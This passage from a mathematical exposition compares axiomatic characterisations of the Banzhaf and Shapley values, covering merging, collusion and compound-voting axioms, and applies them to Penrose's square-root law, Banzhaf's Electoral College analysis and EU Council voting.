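Without anonymity, efficiency is much less restrictive. Weber showed that a probabilistic value is efficient exactly when it averages marginal contributions over joining orders, which can have any probabilities. Abe's rule with one order and its reverse is an example. Anonymity makes all the orders equally likely.

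For semivalues over bodies of every size, Weber gives a different argument based on the distribution of t. If the distribution is not uniform, some level of support is more likely than under a uniform one. In a large enough body with a quota near that level, the voters' values add up to more than 1. The Banzhaf value puts all the probability on t = 1/2, so this happens under simple majority rule, where the values of 101 voters add up to about 8.

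Dubey and colleagues regarded efficiency as a natural axiom for fair division, but they dropped it because they wanted to describe a player's prospects in different roles. A player's chance of deciding a vote is such a prospect, so efficiency is a poor reason to prefer the Shapley value as a measure of influence over yes-or-no decisions. Without efficiency, however, every distribution of t remains possible, so justifying the Banzhaf value in particular requires another axiom, such as a condition on what happens when two players merge.

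## Axioms that force every coalition to count equally

In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), Dubey and Shapley kept transfer, symmetry and the null player property but replaced efficiency. Efficiency requires the voters' values to sum to 1 in every simple game, whereas the replacement axiom requires them to sum to the total number of swings of all voters, divided by 2^(n−1).

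It is enough to prove the result for unanimity games, because transfer extends it to every simple game. In the unanimity game on a set T of t players, a swing for a member of T contains the other t − 1 members and any of the n − t outsiders, so each member has 2^(n−t) swings. The members have t × 2^(n−t) swings in total, and dividing by 2^(n−1) gives t/2^(t−1). As in the uniqueness proof for the Shapley value, the members share this sum equally, so each gets 1/2^(t−1). Feltkamp (1995), in *Alternative axiomatic characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf values*, extended the theorem to all cooperative games and showed that a weaker condition can replace additivity there.

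The axiom assumes the equal weighting it is meant to justify, because counting swings gives a swing with one member the same weight as a swing with ten members. The same proof would single out any other semivalue if the number of swings were replaced with that semivalue's own total. Efficiency is less open to this objection, because one can understand why shares of a prize should add up to the prize without knowing the Shapley weights.

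Some later axioms have the same weakness. A player is necessary if every coalition without him is worth zero, like a voter with a veto. Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and colleagues (2024), in *Necessary players and values*, report a 2019 theorem that the Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies additivity and the null player property and gives a necessary player the mean worth of the coalitions he belongs to. If the last axiom instead gives him the mean of the means for each coalition size, the only such value is the Shapley value. The two versions of the axiom differ only in how they take the average, which is also how the two values differ. In [3; 2, 1, 1], the first voter belongs to four coalitions, worth 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 3/4. The means for sizes one, two and three are 0, 1 and 1, and their mean is 2/3.

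Pitz and Ferraz are more open about assuming equal weights. They study indices that account for how well a coalition's members get on, and when nothing is known about this, they assume that all coalitions are equally probable. This is a reasonable way to set a benchmark, but it doesn't justify the benchmark.

### Moving worth between coalitions

Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance*, need only two axioms, the dummy player axiom and strong transfer invariance. Under strong transfer invariance, player i's value must stay the same if the worth of one coalition containing i falls by some amount and the worth of another coalition containing i rises by the same amount. The axiom places no condition on players who belong to only one of the two coalitions or to neither. Despite its name, it is unrelated to Dubey's transfer axiom for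 simple games.

Player i's Banzhaf value is the total worth of the coalitions with i, minus the total worth of those without, divided by 2^(n−1). Moving worth between two coalitions with i leaves both totals unchanged, so the Banzhaf value satisfies the axiom that such a move must not change i's value.

The Shapley value violates the axiom that moving worth from one coalition to another leaves the value of every player in both coalitions unchanged. Suppose A and B together earn 6, with or without C, and every other coalition earns nothing. Moving 6 from {A, B} to {A, B, C} makes {A, B} worth 0 and {A, B, C} worth 12. The Shapley values of A and B each rise from 3 to 4, because with three players the Shapley weight is 1/6 for joining one other player and 1/3 for joining both. Their Banzhaf values stay at 3, since (6 + 6)/4 = 12/4 = 3. C's Shapley value rises from 0 to 4 and its Banzhaf value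 from 0 to 3, which the axiom allows because C belongs to only one of the two coalitions.

To see why the two axioms are enough, let b be the average of any player i's marginal contributions in an arbitrary game. If i contributes more than b to some coalition, he must contribute less than b to another. We can move worth between these two coalitions, after i has joined each, until one of the two contributions is exactly b. This leaves i's other contributions and the average unchanged, and at least one fewer contribution differs from b. After finitely many moves, i adds b to every coalition. He is then a dummy player whose worth alone is b, so his value is b by the dummy player axiom. None of the moves changed his value, so it was also b in the original game.

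In [3; 2, 1, 1], the first voter contributes 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to each of the other three coalitions he can join. Moving 1/4 of worth from each of his three winning coalitions to the coalition containing only him makes all four contributions 3/4.

The proof deals with one player at a time and uses neither linearity nor symmetry. It needs the dummy player axiom rather than the weaker null player property, because Banzhaf's raw count of swings also gives null players zero and satisfies strong transfer invariance. Béal and colleagues show that the null player property is enough if one adds a third condition, that i's value rises by a fixed amount when every coalition containing i gains that amount.

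The theorem needs few assumptions, but it is hard to imagine anyone accepting strong transfer invariance without already accepting equal weights. Béal and colleagues motivate the axiom by supposing that a coalition's size does not affect how coalitions form. If a value is a weighted sum of marginal contributions, the axiom just means that all coalitions have equal weights. Someone who thinks that {A, B, C} forms twice as often as {A, B} would want A to gain from the move.

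### Merging two players

A more promising axiom concerns what happens when two players become one. Let players i and j merge into a single player p. The new game has one player fewer. A coalition without p is worth what it was before, and a coalition with p is worth what it was with both i and j. A value is 2-efficient if

φ_p(merged game) = φ_i(v) + φ_j(v).

In [3; 2, 1, 1], merging the first two voters gives [3; 3, 1], where the merged voter is a dictator with a value of 1. The two voters' separate Banzhaf values, 3/4 and 1/4, also add up to 1. Their Shapley values, 2/3 and 1/6, add up to only 5/6, so they gain by merging on that measure. In the three-voter unanimity game, two voters who merge see their Shapley total fall from 2/3 to 1/2, while their Banzhaf total stays at 1/2. The normalised Banzhaf index is not 2-efficient either, since it gives the first two voters in [3; 2, 1, 1] a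 total of 4/5 before the merger and 1 after it.

To prove that the Banzhaf value is 2-efficient, take any coalition S that contains neither i nor j. Each of them can join S either before or after the other, so S gives rise to four marginal contributions:

- i joins S: v(S with i) − v(S)
- i joins S and j: v(S with i and j) − v(S with j)
- j joins S: v(S with j) − v(S)
- j joins S and i: v(S with i and j) − v(S with i)

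The worths of S with i alone and S with j alone cancel, so the sum is 2 × [v(S with i and j) − v(S)], twice the merged player's contribution to S. Each contribution has a weight of 1/2^(n−1) in the original game and twice that, 1/2^(n−2), in the merged game, which has n − 1 players. The two sides are therefore equal for every S, and adding them up over all S gives the result.

The cancellation also shows why the weights must be equal. Suppose a semivalue gives weight p_s to a contribution to a coalition of s players. In the sum for i and j, v(S with i) has weight p_s from i joining S and −p_(s+1) from j joining afterwards. No coalition in the merged game contains i without j, so the merged player's value can't depend on v(S with i). For 2-efficiency to hold in every game, p_s must equal p_(s+1) for every s, so all the weights are equal. The dummy player axiom sets them to 1/2^(n−1). The Banzhaf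 value is therefore the only 2-efficient semivalue.

The axiom also explains why the first voter's value rose from 33/64 to 34/64 in the bloc paradox example. He took over the vote of a small voter whose value was 1/64.

### Dropping the other axioms

Lehrer (1988) introduced merging into this literature in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*. He combined versions of three axioms that all semivalues satisfy with a fourth, weaker than 2-efficiency, which requires a merged player's value to be at least the sum of the separate players' values.

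With additivity, the weaker condition that merging never hurts is equivalent to the stronger one that merging makes no difference. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, applies the weaker condition to both a game v and the game −v, in which every worth has the opposite sign. By additivity, every value also has the opposite sign in −v, so if merging never hurts in −v, it never helps in v. Since it also never hurts in v, it makes no difference.

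This trick relies on games that few people would think of when they agree that merging should never hurt. Casajus points out that the theorem fails when restricted to superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no common member never lose worth by joining. On these games, the rule that gives each player only his worth alone also satisfies additivity, symmetry and the dummy player axiom, and merging never hurts under it.

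A similar argument applies to voting rules. A body of two voters may let either pass a proposal alone, [1; 1, 1], or require both, [2; 1, 1]. Merging the voters turns either rule into a dictatorship with a value of 1. The transfer and dummy player axioms imply that the two voters' values, summed over both rules, equal 2. If merging never lowers the voters' combined value, neither rule's total can exceed 1, so each total is exactly 1. But [1; 1, 1] is an improper rule, under which two opposed voters can both win. Without improper rules, the argument fails, and an index that gives a dictator 1 and everyone else 0 satisfies all of Lehrer's axioms. Casajus remarks in a working paper that the theorem still holds under this restriction, but the proof cited there uses the improper rule.

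Nowak (1997), in *On an axiomatization of the Banzhaf value without the additivity axiom*, assumed full 2-efficiency, symmetry and the dummy player axiom. Nowak replaced additivity with a condition from Peyton Young's work on the Shapley value, which requires that a player who makes the same marginal contributions in two games have the same value in both.

In his proof, the powers of two come from merging players. If two members of a unanimity game merge, the result is a unanimity game with one member fewer. By 2-efficiency and symmetry, each of the two had half the value of the merged player. The member of a one-member game has value 1 by the dummy player axiom, so the members of a two-member game have 1/2 each, those of a three-member game have 1/4 each, and so on.

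Nowak then builds other games by adding multiples of unanimity games one at a time. A player who is missing from at least one of these unanimity games makes the same contributions when it is removed, so his value is already known from the game without it. A player who belongs to all of them can merge with one who does not. The merged game has one fewer player, so the merged player's value is already known, and subtracting the partner's value gives his own.

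Nowak also showed that his theorem needs full 2-efficiency. A rule that gives each player his smallest marginal contribution satisfies the other three axioms, and two players never lose by merging under this rule. In [3; 2, 1, 1], the rule gives every voter zero, but if the first two voters merge, the merged voter gets 1.

In *Marginality, differential marginality, and the Banzhaf value* (2011), Casajus replaced two of Nowak's conditions, symmetry and the one about marginal contributions, with a single condition on the difference between two players' values. He believed at the time that none of the remaining axioms was redundant. He retracted this in the 2010 working paper, which appeared in a journal in 2012, and proved there that the Banzhaf value is the only value satisfying 2-efficiency and the dummy player axiom. Linearity, symmetry and Nowak's condition on marginal contributions all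 follow from these two axioms.

### Why two axioms are enough

Casajus builds on an observation of Lehrer's that 2-efficiency determines a value for every game once it is known for games with two players. Pick three players i, j and k from a larger game. Merging each pair in turn gives three smaller games and three equations:

φ_i + φ_j = a, φ_i + φ_k = b, φ_j + φ_k = c,

where a, b and c are the merged players' values. The only solution has φ_i = (a + b − c)/2. For [3; 2, 1, 1], merging the first voter with either of the others makes a dictator, so a and b are 1. Merging the second and third gives [3; 2, 2], in which each voter has 1/2, so c is 1/2. The first voter's value is therefore (1 + 1 − 1/2)/2 = 3/4, which we have found without listing a single swing.

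The remaining step is to find the values in two-player games, which is difficult only when both players matter. In [2; 1, 1] the voters have interchangeable roles, but without a symmetry axiom, no other axiom obviously prevents a value from giving 1 to the first voter and 0 to the second. Casajus rules this out by adding a third voter.

Let the values in the unanimity game with three voters be x, y and z. If voter 3 merges into voter 1, who keeps his name, what remains is [2; 1, 1] between voters 1 and 2, and voter 1 has x + z. If voter 3 merges into voter 2 instead, exactly the same game remains, and voter 2 has y + z. Merging voters 1 and 2 in that game leaves one voter who decides alone, whose value is 1 by the dummy player axiom. Therefore

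x + y + 2z = 1.

Putting each of the other two voters in the role of voter 3 gives x + 2y + z = 1 and 2x + y + z = 1. The three equations have only one solution, x = y = z = 1/4, so each voter in [2; 1, 1] has 1/2. Casajus writes that 2-efficiency "breeds symmetry" in this way. The same three equations give the values for [1; 1, 1], starting from three voters who can each pass a proposal alone. In every other two-voter simple game, one voter is a dictator and the other a dummy, so the dummy player axiom gives the values. The theorem therefore holds for all simple games as well as all cooperative games. When two players in a cooperative game differ in worth, Casajus first moves the difference into an extra dummy player and merges that player back at the end.

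Anonymity follows from 2-efficiency, even without the dummy player axiom. Suppose we add a player k who contributes nothing to any coalition. Merging k into i gives back the original game, while merging i into k gives the same game with k in i's place. By 2-efficiency, the merged player's value in both cases is the sum of i's and k's values in the enlarged game, so k's value in the new game equals i's value in the original. A similar argument shows that nobody else's value changes. We can rename all the players by replacing them one at a time.

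The dummy player axiom still matters, because 2-efficiency alone permits values that ignore what players contribute. For example, a rule that gives every player v(N)/2^(n−1) is 2-efficient, since a merger reduces n by one and so doubles each player's amount, but it gives null players the same amount as everyone else.

Casajus uses "simple game" broadly to mean any game in which every worth is 0 or 1, even if a winning coalition can lose when a player joins it. On this wider class, his two axioms, 2-efficiency and the dummy player axiom, no longer single out the Banzhaf value. Another rule that satisfies both uses the Banzhaf value if the coalition of all players wins and gives everyone zero if it loses. This rule is 2-efficient because merging players never changes whether the coalition of all players wins. The two rules differ in a two-player game where player 1 wins alone but loses when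 player 2 joins. Player 1 contributes 1 to the empty coalition and 0 to player 2, so player 1's Banzhaf value is 1/2, and player 2's is −1/2. The other rule gives both players zero. Adding the transfer axiom excludes that rule. This problem doesn't arise with ordinary voting rules, because the coalition of all voters always wins.

### The conflict with efficiency

No value can satisfy 2-efficiency, the dummy player axiom and efficiency with three or more players, because the first two lead to the Banzhaf value, which is not efficient. Majority rule with three voters, [2; 1, 1, 1], also shows this directly. Any two voters who merge become a dictator, whose value is 1, so by 2-efficiency the values of each pair of voters add up to 1. Each voter must then have 1/2, which gives a total of 3/2, but efficiency requires a total of 1.

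With two players, 2-efficiency does not conflict with efficiency. Merging the players leaves a single player with worth v(N), so 2-efficiency and the dummy player axiom make the two players' values add up to v(N). The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same for two players but differ in larger games. The Banzhaf value keeps the merging players' combined value constant when any two players merge, and Casajus describes the Shapley value's efficiency as the corresponding condition for a merger of all n players.

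Efficiency and 2-efficiency conflict even without the dummy player axiom. Because 2-efficiency implies anonymity, a value satisfying both would give each voter 1/3 in the three-voter unanimity game and 1/2 in the two-voter one. Merging two of the three voters produces the two-voter game, so 2-efficiency would require the merged voter's 1/2 to equal the pair's combined 2/3.

One can soften the condition by keeping the number of players fixed, so that when i and j collude, one of them stays in the game but has no influence. A value satisfies collusion neutrality if the sum of their two values does not change. Van den Brink (2009) proves in *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games* that no value combines collusion neutrality with efficiency and the null player property. Equal division satisfies collusion neutrality and efficiency, because collusion changes neither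 the number of players nor the worth of N. The only linear values that satisfy both divide v(N) in proportions fixed in advance, whatever the players contribute. Giving up the null player property is therefore a serious drawback in a measure of influence.

The published version, *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012), shows that all three conditions become compatible if players can cooperate only along the links of a communication network without cycles, so that only connected coalitions can form. This does not help in a legislature where any member may vote with any other.

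### Collusion without a merger

Players can collude in several ways, and the axioms for these agreements help explain what 2-efficiency requires. Haller (1994) studied proxy agreements, in which one player acts for both and the other gives up his say, and association agreements, in which either player can act for both. Malawski added distrust, in which neither player can act without the other. All three agreements leave the worth of a coalition unchanged if it contains both players or neither, so they differ only in the worth of a coalition that contains just one of them.

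An association agreement between the second and third voters in [3; 2, 1, 1] makes no difference, because the first voter already needs only one of them to win.

| Agreement between voters 2 and 3 | Who must be in a winning coalition | Sum of their Banzhaf values | Sum of their Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or association | Voter 1 and at least one of them | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 |
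| Proxy held by voter 2 | Voters 1 and 2 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |
| Distrust | All three | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |

Under the Shapley value, two voters facing a third with a veto have the most power when a decision also requires both of their votes. If all three must agree, a proxy agreement between the two lowers their total from 2/3 to 1/2, and an association agreement lowers it to 1/3. Haller found that proxy agreements weaken a pair in some weighted voting games, and that association agreements do so under one person, one vote when the quota is high enough. Neither agreement ever changes the sum of the two players' Banzhaf values because, as in the merger proof, the worth of a coalition with only one of them cancels out of the sum.

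Haller and Malawski used these conditions together with linearity or symmetry to characterise the Banzhaf value. Casajus later proved that the conditions are equivalent, and that any one of them characterises the value together with the dummy player axiom if there are more than two players. With only two players, the conditions determine the sum of the players' values but not how it is split, because there is no third player to collude with. For example, a rule that gives player 1 the whole gain from cooperation would satisfy the conditions and the dummy player axiom.

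### Weaker conditions on pairs and coalitions

Haimanko (2018), in *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index*, uses a much weaker requirement than 2-efficiency. The combined power of two voters in a simple game must equal the power of some single voter in some simple game. That voter need not be a merger of the two, and the second game need not be related to the first. Together with transfer, symmetry, the dummy player axiom and a slightly strengthened form of positivity, this requirement singles out the Banzhaf value.

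The Banzhaf value passes the test because a merged voter always has the required power. In the earlier game [3; 2, 1, 1], the Shapley–Shubik index gives the first two voters a combined power of 5/6, but no voter in any three-voter simple game has an index of 5/6. Such a voter would have to decide the outcome in every case except when one particular colleague alone is in favour. That colleague would then have to be able to win alone, and could also win with the third voter, so there would be a second case that the voter did not decide. With six voters, an index of 5/6 is possible for a voter who has a veto and needs the support of any one of the other five.

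In *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, Laruelle and Valenciano characterised both indices with the same axioms except one, then added conditions to set the zero and the unit of measurement. The axiom that differs concerns a minimal change in a voting rule, in which a winning coalition that cannot spare any member becomes a losing one. Its members lose power and the voters outside it gain. The members' total loss equals the outsiders' total gain under the Shapley–Shubik index, whereas under the Banzhaf index the average loss per member equals the average gain per outsider.

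If the first two voters in [3; 2, 1, 1] can no longer pass a proposal by themselves, a proposal passes only when the first and third voters both support it, with or without the second.

| Voter | Change in Banzhaf value | Change in Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 to 1/2, a loss of 1/4 | 2/3 to 1/2, a loss of 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 to 0, a loss of 1/4 | 1/6 to 0, a loss of 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4 | 1/6 to 1/2, a gain of 1/3 |

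This is probably the clearest statement of the difference between the two indices. If power is a share of something fixed, whatever the first two voters lose has to go to the third. If power is the ability to change a decision, each of the three has gained or lost one situation in which he can do so, and the totals need not balance. But these gains and losses are equal in size only if the situations are counted equally, because the third voter's new swing contains two other voters, while the swings that the first two lose contain one each.

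### Do any of these axioms justify equal weights?

The merging axiom, 2-efficiency, is the best candidate for an independent reason to weight coalitions equally. It mentions neither how large a coalition is nor how often it forms, so a person could accept it for other reasons before discovering that it leads to equal weights. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) recommends it where players can combine into groups, as in alliances, or in federated learning, where several clients train a model together and may be treated as one. When the choice between counting two units as one player or two is arbitrary, it is convenient if their total value doesn't depend on that choice.

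This protection is limited, however. In [2; 1, 1, 1], the three voters' values add up to 3/2, but if all three merge, the resulting voter has a value of 1. Merging only the first two preserves their total but reduces the third voter's value from 1/2 to 0. So 2-efficiency does not make results independent of how finely the players are divided.

It is also unclear why influence should add up in this way. Suppose that the other voters have already voted, and that i and j could decide the result if they voted as a bloc. When they vote separately, each decides the result if the other votes yes and the proposal needs both of their votes, or if the other votes no and one of their votes is enough. If each votes yes with probability 1/2, each decides with probability 1/2 in both situations, so their chances add up to 1, the same as the bloc's. If each votes yes with probability 0.9 instead, the bloc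 still decides for certain, but their separate chances add up to 1.8 when the proposal needs both votes and to 0.2 when one is enough.

In a model of independent voters who all have the same fixed probability of voting yes, 2-efficiency holds for every voting rule only if that probability is one half. The axiom follows from this coin-flip model, but someone who rejects the model has little reason to accept the axiom, because two people who can each change an outcome do not obviously have twice the influence of one. The collusion axioms have the same problem, and so does Haimanko's axiom, even though it is weaker.

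The theorems still show what using the Banzhaf value commits a person to. One cannot keep equal weights and give up neutrality to mergers, or keep neutrality and require the values to add up to 1. But if someone doubts that the other voters are as likely to vote yes as no, none of the theorems gives them much reason to accept equal weights. *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* avoids adding one voter's power to another's. It uses an axiom that instead multiplies a voter's power over a delegate by the delegate's power over the final decision.

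## Voting in two stages

Citizens often elect representatives who vote on their behalf. American voters choose presidential electors state by state, and national electorates choose the governments that vote in the Council of the European Union. Game theorists call this kind of two-stage rule a compound game. Each constituency has its own simple game, usually majority rule, and its delegate votes yes in the council when the citizens in favour form a winning coalition in that game. The proposal passes when the delegates in favour form a winning coalition in the council.

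Suppose five citizens elect a council of three, which decides by majority. Citizens A and E each form a constituency of their own, while B, C and D choose the third delegate by majority. B decides the outcome when C and D disagree and A and E also disagree. This happens in 2 × 2 = 4 of the 16 coalitions of the other four citizens, so B's Banzhaf value is 1/4. This equals the product of B's value within his constituency, which is 1/2, and his delegate's value in the council, which is also 1/2.

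### When the values multiply

A citizen decides the final outcome if his vote decides how his delegate votes and the delegate's vote decides the council's. The first event depends only on the other votes in his constituency, and the second only on votes in other constituencies. If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, the two events are independent, so the probability that he decides the outcome is the product of their probabilities. The first probability is the citizen's Banzhaf value within the constituency. The second is the delegate's Banzhaf value in the council, provided that every other constituency is equally likely to go either way.

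Majority rule with an odd number of citizens meets this condition, because reversing every vote reverses the result. Any constant-sum simple game, in which exactly one of two opposing camps always wins, also meets it. With an even number of citizens, a tie counts as a no, but in a constituency of a million this only lowers the chance of a yes from 0.5 to about 0.4996.

The rule can fail badly in small constituencies. Suppose a council of two needs both delegates' votes to pass a proposal. Citizen A is alone in one constituency. B and C share the other, and their delegate votes yes only if both of them do. A proposal therefore passes only if all three citizens vote yes, so each has a value of 1/4. The product for A is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, twice the correct value, because the other delegate votes yes only a quarter of the time. The products for B and C are correct, since A's delegate is equally likely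 to vote yes or no.

The Shapley value does not multiply across the two stages even when the condition holds. In the five-citizen example, each of B's four swings contains two other citizens and has a Shapley weight of 1/30, so B's Shapley value is 4/30, or 2/15. B's value within his constituency is 1/3 and his delegate's value in the council is 1/3, so the product is 1/9. In Straffin's model with a common standard, a shared probability near one half makes close votes more likely in both the constituency and the council, so the two events are not independent.

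According to *The Algebraic Structures of Social Organizations* (Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio, 2025), Shapley noticed this, and Owen responded in 1977 with a variant of the Shapley value that does respect composition. Owen's variant uses only the joining orders in which each constituency's members arrive together. When B joins, every other constituency is then either entirely in or entirely out, and B's value is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. But the variant gives up the assumption that all orders are equally likely.

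### Composition beyond voting

Shapley defined compound games for simple games in the 1950s, and Owen extended the definition in 1964 to games with no negative worths in which N is worth 1. Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio define composition for every cooperative game. Let v be the council's game and w the game of a constituency M, whose members replace delegate d. For a coalition made up of other council members R and citizens T from the constituency, the new worth is

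w(M) × v(R) + [v(R with d) − v(R)] × w(T).

If both games are simple, this is v(R with d) when T wins the constituency and v(R) when it loses. In general, the citizens in T contribute part of what their delegate would have added, in proportion to T's worth.

When citizen j joins, only w(T) changes. His marginal contribution is therefore

[v(R with d) − v(R)] × [w(T with j) − w(T)].

Each R occurs with each T exactly once, so the average of this product is the product of the two averages, which are the delegate's Banzhaf value and the citizen's. The product rule therefore holds in every cooperative game when citizens replace one delegate. It requires no condition on w because the other council members are still individuals.

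The condition matters for those other members because their values depend on the average worth of the constituency's coalitions. If the average of w(T) is half of w(M), which for voting means an even chance of a yes, replacing the delegate only multiplies their values by w(M). One can then replace the other delegates one after another.

Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio also state a formula for the Banzhaf value of a composite game, but it contradicts their definition of composition. The formula uses the Shapley value of the constituency's game. In the three-citizen example where everyone must agree, it gives B and C 1/8 each instead of 1/4. The journal version, *The algebraic structures of social organizations* (2026), contains the same error.

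Their main result is that composition gives cooperative games the structure of an operad, an algebraic system for inserting operations into one another in which the order of insertion does not matter. Games can therefore have any number of layers. For example, a French citizen helps elect a member of parliament, the parliament supports a government, and the government votes in Brussels. The citizen's Banzhaf value is the product of the values at the three layers if the other constituencies and countries are equally likely to vote either way.

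### Turning the product rule into an axiom

In 1978 Owen used compound games to characterise the Banzhaf value. Pradeep Dubey, Ezra Einy and Ori Haimanko did so with only three axioms in *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005). Their theorem covers simple games. The composition axiom requires that, when every constituency's game is constant-sum, a citizen's power equals his power in the constituency multiplied by his delegate's power in the council. The second axiom is transfer. The third is a strong form of positivity: nobody's power may be below zero, and in every game somebody's must be above it.

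The last requirement is needed to rule out the index that gives a voter 1 if he can pass a proposal alone and 0 otherwise. This index satisfies transfer. It also multiplies across the two stages, because a citizen can pass a proposal alone only if he can carry his constituency alone and his delegate can carry the council alone. But it gives everyone zero under majority rule with three voters.

Composition leads to equal weights because one half is the only probability of a yes vote, strictly between 0 and 1, that is the same for citizens and delegates in every constant-sum constituency. If every citizen independently votes yes with probability 0.6, a constituency of three votes yes with probability 0.648, and a constituency of a million is almost certain to. The delegates are then more likely to vote yes than the citizens are, so a measure that uses 0.6 at both levels gives the wrong product.

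In 2019 Haimanko weakened the axiom to one he called composition independence. Under this axiom, a citizen's power may depend on the rules of his own constituency and the council, but not on how other constituencies choose their delegates, provided that those constituencies' games are constant-sum. In the five-citizen example, A's Banzhaf value is 1/2 whether the third delegate represents one citizen or three. A's Shapley value is 1/3 if that delegate represents one citizen but 3/10 if he represents three.

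For simple games, Haimanko characterized the Banzhaf value by combining this axiom with transfer, positivity, symmetry, the dummy player axiom and a mild condition that the weakest voter's power cannot stay above some fixed positive level as the number of voters grows. The condition excludes, for example, the average of the Banzhaf value and the index that gives power only to voters who can win alone. If any of n voters can pass a proposal alone, this average gives each of them more than 1/2, however large n is. The characterization also holds for all cooperative games with finitely many players if additivity replaces transfer.

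Composition is easier to defend than the merging axioms, since it makes sense to multiply a person's chance of swaying a delegate by the delegate's chance of swaying the council. Using the same measure at both levels is harder to justify. Someone who expects citizens to lean towards yes should expect large constituencies to be more predictable than small ones, and so should reject even composition independence. These axioms still have a practical advantage over the merging axioms, because if each constituency is equally likely to go either way, an analyst can compare citizens without knowing anything else about how the other constituencies vote.

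### Penrose's square-root law

The product rule leaves one quantity to calculate, a citizen's value within a large constituency. Let n = 2m + 1 citizens decide by majority. One of them decides the result when the other 2m split evenly, so his value is

(2m)! / (m! × m! × 2^(2m)).

For large m, Stirling's formula gives m! ≈ √(2πm) × (m/e)^m. Substituting it for all three factorials cancels the powers of m, e and 2, which leaves

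√(4πm) / (2πm) = 1/√(πm) ≈ √(2/(πn)).

For nine citizens the exact value is 35/128, or 0.273, and the approximation is 0.266. A citizen's value is about 0.0008 in a constituency of a million and about 0.0004 in one of four million. Making a constituency four times as large only halves each citizen's value, because the chance of an even split shrinks with the square root of the number of voters.

The delegates' values must therefore be proportional to the square root of their constituencies' populations if all citizens are to have equal values. A delegate for four million people should have twice the Banzhaf value of a delegate for one million. If he has four times the value, each of his constituents has twice the influence of a citizen in the smaller constituency. Penrose proposed this rule in 1946 for a world assembly.

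The law applies to delegates' values, which can differ from their votes, as they did on the Nassau board. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski proposed giving each EU country votes in proportion to the square root of its population. With 27 members, a quota of about 61.6 percent makes the countries' Banzhaf values nearly proportional to their votes, and so citizens' values nearly equal. But equality between citizens is only one aim. Kovács and colleagues report that Felsenthal and Machover judged the quotas in the 2001 Treaty of Nice fair to citizens, but so high that they would almost paralyse the Council.

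An extra layer of representation hardly affects the law. Suppose a country of n citizens has k equal constituencies, whose delegates decide by majority. For large numbers, a citizen's value is

√(2k/(πn)) × √(2/(πk)) = (2/π)/√n.

The number of constituencies cancels out. Each citizen has about 20 percent less influence than in a direct vote, but his value is still inversely proportional to the square root of the population. Even with only nine citizens, in three constituencies of three, each has a lower value than in a direct vote, 1/4 compared with 0.273. The square-root law is much more sensitive to the assumption that votes are independent and equally likely to go either way, which election data contradict, than to the division into constituencies.

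### The Electoral College

Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, argued that the United States Electoral College favoured the largest states. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. Many people thought that the system favoured small states, which have more electors per resident because every state has two electors in addition to one for each of its members of the House of Representatives.

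Banzhaf first used a computer to measure how often each state's bloc of votes could change the result in the Electoral College. The Shapley–Shubik index and his own measure gave similar results. He then used the square-root law to find a resident's chance of changing how the state cast its bloc, using populations from the 1960 census in place of numbers of voters. He multiplied the two figures to get the resident's voting power, then rescaled the results so that the lowest, for the District of Columbia, was 1.

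New York had 74 times Alaska's population, so a New Yorker had about one ninth of an Alaskan's chance of changing the result in his own state. But New York had 43 electoral votes to Alaska's 3, and Banzhaf's figures imply that its bloc had about 15.5 times the power of Alaska's. A New Yorker therefore had 1.8 times an Alaskan's voting power. The District of Columbia also had 3 electoral votes but over three times Alaska's population, so a New Yorker had 3.312 times the voting power of a District resident.

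Banzhaf made the same comparison for two proposed reforms. Under the proportional plan, each state would divide its electoral votes according to the popular vote, so a resident's power would be proportional to the state's electoral votes per head. Under the district plan, each congressional district would choose one elector and the whole state would choose two, so Banzhaf added together a resident's influence through the district and through the state.

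| | Population, 1960 | Electoral votes | Existing system | Proportional plan | District plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 16,782,304 | 43 | 3.312 | 1.007 | 1.000 |
| California | 15,717,204 | 40 | 3.162 | 1.000 | 1.004 |
| Ohio | 9,706,397 | 26 | 2.539 | 1.053 | 1.080 |
| Nebraska | 1,411,330 | 5 | 1.231 | 1.392 | 1.532 |
| District of Columbia | 763,956 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.543 | 1.673 |
| Alaska | 226,167 | 3 | 1.838 | 5.212 | 3.075 |

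In each of the last three columns, 1 is the power of the weakest citizens under that system, so figures can be compared only within a column. Both reforms would reverse the advantage of the large states. Banzhaf wrote that both would create greater inequalities than the existing system. His figures support this for the proportional plan, where the largest ratio is 5.212, but not for the district plan, where it is 3.075. However, he assumed equal districts within each state, which makes the district plan look fairer than it would have been in 1968. The product rule is also less reliable for that plan, because the same citizens choose the district's elector and the state's two, so the results are not independent. Only a direct national vote would give everyone equal power.

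As indirect support, Banzhaf pointed out that New Yorkers had filled 26 of the 100 places on the main parties' tickets in the last 25 presidential elections. This is weak evidence, since New York was also the country's financial and publishing centre. He stressed that he was measuring the rules and not any particular election. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state, for example, has much less chance of changing the result than these figures imply.

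### The Council of the European Union

The Council's double majority has a population requirement, which weights countries by size, and a requirement for a number of states, which counts them equally. Kovács and colleagues calculated the normalised Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index for the 27 current members and for two enlargements. They left out the rule that a blocking minority needs at least four countries, because it affects only a few coalitions.

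They studied countries, but the square-root law extends their results to citizens. Assuming each government's vote is the result of a national majority vote, dividing each country's index by the square root of its population gives the relative influence of its citizens. The last column is scaled so that a Dutch citizen's influence is 1.

| Country | Share of EU population | Normalised Banzhaf index | Influence of one citizen |
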